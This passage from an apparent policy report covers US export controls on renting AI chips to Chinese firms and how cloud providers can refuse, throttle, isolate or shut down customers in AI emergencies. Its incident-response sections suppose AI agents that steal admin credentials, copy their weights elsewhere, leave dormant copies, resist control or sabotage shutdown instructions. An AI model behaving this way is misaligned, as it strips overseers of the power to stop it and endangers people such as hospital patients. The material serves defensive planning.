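Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also point out that the rule is unclear about whether an operator must add together the chips used by separate Chinese customers. If so, two unrelated companies with 400 H100s each would take a data centre over the limit, even though each is well below it on its own.

### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre doesn't need a licence for computing power that a covered company uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and the system must not generate new content.

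BIS says recommendation systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception for these systems lets large Chinese internet companies keep some of their existing services on foreign servers, but it also gives them a reason to label other work as recommendation. The published tests of training detectors did not examine whether usage readings could distinguish training a recommendation system from training a language model. Data centre operators may therefore have to rely on a customer's word and on whether the amount of hardware looks plausible for that customer's shopping or video business.

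### Existing services and the 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to companies covered by the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so they depend on how quickly BIS decides. Data centres that continue without a licence risk restrictions on future exports to them.

The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS appears to mean more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS has not identified which prohibition such a licence would lift. A data centre's operator may therefore not know whether it will be breaking the law after the deadline or only making it harder to buy more chips.

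BIS has also reinterpreted the 2023 control on sales, which covers chips "for an entity" based in China or another embargoed country. Most companies took this phrase to mean the company buying or receiving the chips. BIS now says the phrase has always included a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

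The two controls catch different data centres, as these examples with H100s show.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips used by one Chinese company | New limit (more than 12 million TPP) | 2023 control, as BIS reads it (more than 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | Below: 4.7 million | Applies: 75% |
| 5,000 | 500 | Below: 7.9 million | Does not apply: 10% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | Above: 15.8 million | Does not apply: 20% |
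| 5,000 | 3,000 | Above: 47.5 million | Applies: 60% |

An operator that met Nvidia's 51% condition would comply with the older control but could still exceed the new limit many times over.

Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, with good reason. BIS had said for years that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, so a company that sold chips to a data centre with a Chinese tenant had some grounds to think the sale was legal. The change also creates a risk for suppliers whether or not they report past sales. If they report one, they may be admitting a violation that a court would not have found, but if they say nothing, BIS may later treat their silence as an aggravating factor.

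### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not cover chips in US data centres, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* draws this conclusion from the wording of section 744.24 and from BIS's references to foreign data centres in its explanation.

A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could therefore try to rent them from a provider in Virginia. The rule also might not have stopped Shenzhen University. It would have applied only if the university's chips were outside the United States and the data centre provided more than 12 million TPP to customers from the countries covered.

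American courts can order a provider to hand over records or end a service at a US data centre, so some people might prefer Chinese customers to use data centres there. But unless the 2024 draft rule on identity checks takes effect, a US provider has less reason to check whether a customer has a hidden Chinese owner than a Malaysian data centre does if it wants to buy more chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the dispute over authority

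The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would add remote access to what BIS can control. It would do this by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers. BIS could then presumably require a licence for the remote use of chips in the United States as well as abroad. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519.

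Neither bill had become law when BIS issued its rule. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them, unless the text had already become law as part of another bill, such as the annual defence authorisation.

The bill matters to the dispute over the new rule because BIS had argued for the bill. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law, and doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule without one. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, said in June that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for training on US chips over the cloud, a statement that opponents of the rule could now cite.

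BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. It can also answer the objection on technical grounds, because the rule requires a licence for the chip rather than the rental. This argument is strongest when a supplier is about to ship chips, since export licences have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. An agency may also support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it already has. Wiley read the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud computing rather than abolishing it.

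The argument is weaker when a data centre already has the chips and takes on a new customer. BIS then has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of equipment, even though the equipment has not moved and the same company still operates it. The 90-day deadline for existing services is even harder to defend, because neither the equipment nor its use has changed. A court could accept the control on new sales but reject the duties on existing data centres, which would leave Chinese customers free to keep using chips already installed.

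The government also appears to have been divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale interprets this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

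### The case for the rule

Supporters of controls on rented computing power argue that refusing to sell a company 10,000 chips achieves little if it can rent the same chips for as long as it likes, because it can train the same model either way. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is particularly concerned about models that could help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks.

The rule also gives data centres a commercial reason to check their customers. BIS has few means of inspecting a Malaysian company's accounts, but Nvidia and the server makers can refuse to supply it. An operator that wants next year's chips therefore has to satisfy its suppliers, who risk penalties themselves. The 2024 draft on identity checks similarly relied on US providers to supervise foreign resellers, but the threat here is stronger because operators have few other sources of advanced chips.

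A limit of 12 million TPP does not affect most small customers. A Chinese start-up that rents eight H100s, for example, uses about 1% of it. A company training a frontier model would have to exceed the limit by a wide margin, so suppliers can recognise such a customer without precise measurements.

### The case against

The first difficulty is enforcement. The threat of losing future supplies does little to deter an operator that already has all the chips it needs or buys them from smugglers. Customers can hide behind shell companies or split their work among unconnected data centres. An exporter also has to judge facts about its customer's customers that may change the day after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to have trouble measuring aggregate TPP across all their customers, especially where several sites share the work. Law firms have an interest in stressing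 such problems because they sell advice on them, but elastic computing does make the task hard because a customer's share of a pool can rise above the limit for just an hour. The operator's quota system would have to prevent this automatically.

Foreign governments and companies bear much of the burden. A university in Brazil or a bank in Thailand now needs a US licence to get new chips even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American company in the same country only has to file a monthly report. This gives US cloud providers an advantage in all five countries. BIS also threatens further measures, including import restrictions and tighter export controls, against governments that tolerate evasion. Protests from allies contributed to the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule singles out fewer countries, but those countries have more reason to object.

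Chinese customers may also switch to chips that BIS does not control. US suppliers would then lose sales, and Washington would lose its influence over how those customers use their computing power. An operator in Malaysia that rents Nvidia chips to a Chinese company can see how many the company uses and can end its access, but nobody outside China can do either once the company has its own cluster of Chinese chips.

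The rule tries to limit this alternative through a third set of provisions, which make it harder for chip designers in China and several other countries to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers. They do not stop production inside China, so the strength of the objection depends on how many good chips Chinese factories can make. As long as they can make only a few, the rule will delay Chinese developers more than it encourages them to switch. If production grows quickly, the delay will be short and the loss of influence will last longer.

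US policy on sales also weakens the case for strict limits on rental. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). If BIS approves many of those sales, a Chinese company could own H200s at home, while a data centre abroad would need a separate licence to rent it 758 of them. The United States would find it much harder to monitor or take back a chip in China than one in Malaysia. The new rental rule will make the most difference for chips that BIS doesn't allow to be sold to China at all, and its effect will depend on whether BIS is equally strict about licences to rent them out.

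## Refusing, limiting and cutting off service

The November 2026 export rule works only if data centres turn some customers away. Identity checks and usage monitoring also achieve little unless someone can refuse, restrict or stop the service. Providers already do this to customers who don't pay or who send spam, but they can't take some of the actions a regulator might want.

### What a provider can stop

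Heim and colleagues describe measures ranging from delaying an order to closing an account. The measures differ mainly in how much the provider has to know.

| Action | What the provider has to know | Can it do this today? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a large cluster until the customer shows a licence or proof of notice | The size of the order and whether the document is valid | Yes, once a law or contract says which document to ask for |
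| Cap or reduce resources | Which account to limit | Yes, with ordinary quotas |
| Suspend an account | Which account to suspend | Yes, routinely |
| Stop one job | Which machines the job runs on | Yes, if the customer or the usage readings identify them |
| Stop one model wherever it runs | What is on every customer's machines | No |

Refusing to provide a cluster is simpler than limiting or cutting off service because nothing is running yet. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers withhold computing power above a threshold until the developer shows that it has notified the government or received approval.

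Heim and colleagues compare slowing a customer down to a bank holding a payment while it investigates. The effect depends on what the customer is doing. Cutting 38,000 H100s to 9,500 would stretch a 90-day training run to about a year, and the developer would have to restart the run from its last saved version. The same cut would do little to stop someone from using a finished model to cause harm, because even eight chips can run dozens of copies.

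If a regulator withdraws its approval of a model after an accident, a company that offers the model as a ready-made service can switch it off for all its users. The model is harder to find on rented machines, because its weights are stored as a file on a customer's disk, often encrypted, and a fingerprint would find only exact copies. A provider could instead run only models that came with a valid signed report, but then every ordinary customer would need one too.

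### Responding to an emergency

Suppose the police tell a provider that an AI system is running on its machines without anyone's authorisation and attacking a hospital's network. They give the provider one network address and the time of an attack.

When a provider receives a warning about activity from one of its IP addresses, it first has to check that the warning is genuine, because forging one would be an easy way to take a competitor offline. It then looks up which virtual machine used the address at that time and which account rented the machine. If hundreds of customers share the address, it also needs connection records. From the account, staff can find other machines started with the same key, and any that exchange data with them. They still don't know which model is running or whether the customer launched it on purpose.

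When staff question the customer, they should telephone someone whose identity the provider has already checked, because an agent that has taken over an administrator's credentials may be able to read the account's email.

A provider can isolate a customer's account by blocking its machines' network connections, cancelling its keys and setting its quota to zero so that nothing new can start. The provider can reverse all of this quickly, so isolation makes sense even when staff are only fairly sure that it is needed. Isolation may still interrupt a legitimate service that the customer runs on the same account.

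The provider should save evidence before it shuts the machines down, because their files may be lost when they stop. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which takes about 11 minutes to copy at 1 gigabyte per second. This delay does little harm if the provider has already cut the machines off from the network, but it could do serious harm if an attack is still going on. The provider can store the copy without reading it and let a court decide who may open it. If the customer uses confidential computing, the copied memory will be unreadable, and billing and connection records may be the best evidence.

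The next decision is how much to shut down. If the system is using 640 of the 20,000 chips in a data centre, closing the whole building would stop about 30 chips used by other customers for every chip used by the system. Closing a cloud region, a group of data centres that serve one area, would do far more damage. An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 disrupted banks, government websites, messaging platforms and games companies, according to SCL's *Data centres*.

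In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates measures confined to one data centre from wider ones, such as shutting down cloud regions. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump in scale between the two, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three.

The paper also recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that resist control. If agents overload a network by competing for resources, an automatic cut-off can separate them and reset quickly, much like a brief trading halt on a stock exchange. If an AI system resists control, officials would keep each restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

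Gruetzemacher wants automatic cut-offs to disconnect the system if they fail. This is sensible for a dangerous experiment but disruptive across a whole cloud. If a provider installed 1,000 cut-offs and each failed once in ten years, it would have about two accidental disconnections a week.

Stopping the machines may not end the emergency, because the model's weights may already have been copied elsewhere. Connection records show how much data left the machines and where it went. A transfer large enough to contain the weights is a useful lead, but customers often move large files for other reasons. The destination may belong to another provider, which then has to decide whether to act on a competitor's warning. If the destination is abroad, the police may need help from another government.

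The think tank Chatham House recommends drafting crisis agreements in advance, as the United States did with an amendment to the Montreal Protocol years before governments were ready to adopt it. For cloud providers, such an agreement could name a contact at each company and specify what evidence justifies isolating an account.

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting restrictions before removing the threat brings back the original danger. An AI system could leave dormant copies that restart once the network is open again. The provider should therefore rebuild the affected machines from clean software and return them to service with limited connections at first.

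Organisations are poorly prepared for this. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Practice matters because even a developer with full access to its own system can be slow to act, as OpenAI was in stopping its training run in September 2026.

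### Contracts and government orders

A provider's right to cut off a customer usually comes from their contract, and the terms can be broad. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* quotes terms under which Anthropic may suspend its service if providing it would become illegal or materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. NEPIC adds that hosting a model in Britain does not prevent a foreign company from shutting it down remotely.

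A court order or sanctions can also require a provider to cut off service, but governments have few powers designed for dangerous AI systems. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a customer, foreign or American, from training a frontier model that might later be misused. The new export rule lets the government restrict some rentals abroad, but those restrictions don't depend on whether a particular AI system is out of control.

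Two members of Congress proposed a more direct power after the attack on Hugging Face. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, large developers would have to be able to block users, reduce a system's computing power, disable individual abilities or shut the system down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to take these steps if, for example, an AI system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or if its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

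An order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin by limiting the model's users or computing power. The developer would carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then inspect its sites and data. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

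The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent. At the September 2026 price for an H100 and 34% utilisation, that is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If rental prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied.

To be covered by the bill, a company must also operate the system, offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill would do little in the hospital example if the attacker were a published model running on rented chips, because no company of that size would be operating the model and the bill places no duties on a provider that only rents out the chips.

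Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as good enough and stop competing on safety. His first objection is persuasive because an attack can spread within minutes, while the Secretary would have to establish what had happened and consult two other senior officials. The power would be more useful if a developer refused to stop a system or if a danger developed over days.

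British MPs from several parties have backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The amendment, set out in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow regulations under which a minister could shut down a data centre, or an AI system there, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group Control AI supports it.

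Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days.

The amendment covers only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it appears to miss a model that is still in training or one that an agent has secretly copied. A-Team Insight points out that an application spread across several sites may keep running when one data centre closes. A power to isolate particular accounts at every provider would suit such cases better, with closing data centres as a last resort.

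Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government has resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

### Past cut-offs and the risk of mistakes

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was back online with another host about a month later.

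In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's content. The case shows that a provider can use its own records alone to enforce its terms against a government, though Microsoft acted only after journalists had done much of the investigating.

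Microsoft had also cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, that July after the EU sanctioned the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored service about a week after suspending it.

Parler and Nayara both had the money to sue. A small firm that rents one machine may not, and terms like Anthropic's would leave it without compensation. A provider that wrongly suspends such a firm loses only a few hundred dollars a day, compared with about $3 million for a customer that rents 38,000 H100s. Providers therefore have a reason to act hastily against small customers and slowly against large ones, whose systems may be more dangerous.

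The British amendment partly addresses this problem. If officials used its enforcement powers to close premises or turn off systems, they would have to give written reasons, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation. The amendment gives no such right to the data centre's other customers, who might lose service without having done anything wrong.

Heim and colleagues also want an appeals process. A court case is too slow for a customer that will run out of money in a week, so a provider could give its reasons at once, have someone uninvolved in the decision review it within a day, and keep the customer's data until the dispute is over. Where safety permits, it could also let the customer run the disputed job without a network connection during the review.

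### Who supervises the provider

Any of these powers can fail if the provider doesn't want to use it. Suspending Anthropic for a week could cost SpaceX about $700 million, at the payment rate due from December 2026. Providers also own stakes in AI companies, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon does in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

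Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so there may be no outside company that could refuse them service.

The easiest remedy is to treat a cloud company's own AI team as a customer. It would have its own account, quota and usage records, and would send the same reports as an outside developer. Large companies already need much of this information to divide chips among their projects. But the team and the people who monitor it ultimately work for the same management, which can overrule a refusal or alter a report.

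An outside auditor could check the records against evidence that is harder to falsify. Suppose a company has bought 100,000 H100s and reports that customers use 60,000 and its own AI team uses 20,000. The auditor would ask about the other 20,000, which would draw about 25 megawatts if they were running. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks and a register of chip sales, which would make such comparisons possible. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers, who may know what the chips were used for even if an auditor can tell only that they were running.

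Licensing large data centres would give a regulator more power. A licence could, for example, require emergency exercises or a safety officer whom the AI team's managers can't dismiss. But a regulator could hardly withdraw the licence of a provider that serves banks and hospitals. Heim and colleagues propose a more credible penalty, making access to the newest chips depend on compliance.

Licensing would also suit the largest companies, which can most easily afford the legal costs. Interconnected made a similar point about customer reporting in 2023, noting that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea. The cost of licensing is easiest to justify for providers that train frontier models themselves or depend heavily on a company that does. For them, internal reporting with an outside audit is a sensible first step, because a regulator can't enforce a licence without reliable records.

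Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that allow clusters above a compute threshold to be shut down automatically or remotely, which would reduce reliance on the provider's goodwill. This would remove the provider's conflict of interest, but whoever controlled the mechanism, or stole access to it, could disable data centres in other countries.

### Duties in China, the UK and the EU

China regulates companies that offer generative AI more directly than those that rent out chips. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that companies whose models could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register those models and pass a security assessment before release. Article 14 of the same rules requires companies to act against users who break the law, for example by suspending their service, and to report them to the authorities. A company that only rents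 out chips, by contrast, may not know that a model is running on them.

The UK already regulates cloud services under its 2018 cybersecurity rules. According to Mondaq, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. The communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them. At the power use assumed earlier, these thresholds equal about 800 and 8,000 H100s. A company training models in its own data centre could therefore have ten times the capacity of a commercial provider before the rules applied, even though nobody outside the company would be checking its work.

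The bill was still before Parliament in October 2026. On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause that would allow inspections and tests of AI companies anywhere in the world. Such inspections could provide part of the outside check that internal computing lacks. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

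In the EU, the AI Act regulates AI systems and models, while other laws deal with the cloud. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists the main ones. The NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity at cloud providers and data centres. A law on the financial sector requires critical providers to manage risks and test their response to incidents. The Data Act makes it easier to change providers, which helps customers who have lost their service. In November 2025, the Commission opened three investigations into competition in cloud computing. As the Commission describes them, these laws aim to keep services secure, reliable and competitive. They do not give providers a general duty to look for dangerous AI workloads.

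The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 for a different reason. Three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and the Commission fears that a foreign decision could interrupt services. The act would create several levels of protection against foreign control, and governments would assess which public services need each level. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) says the criteria would help public bodies choose providers.

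According to BCLP's *If you build it, will they come?* (2026), non-European providers would have to show that no national law can compel them to degrade or disrupt their service to meet these levels. That would protect a European hospital from disruptions caused by a political dispute with Washington. But a US law requiring American providers to isolate a dangerous AI system could count against them in Europe, even though the hospital might benefit from the isolation. The EU could avoid this by exempting narrow emergency orders that a European authority reviews promptly.
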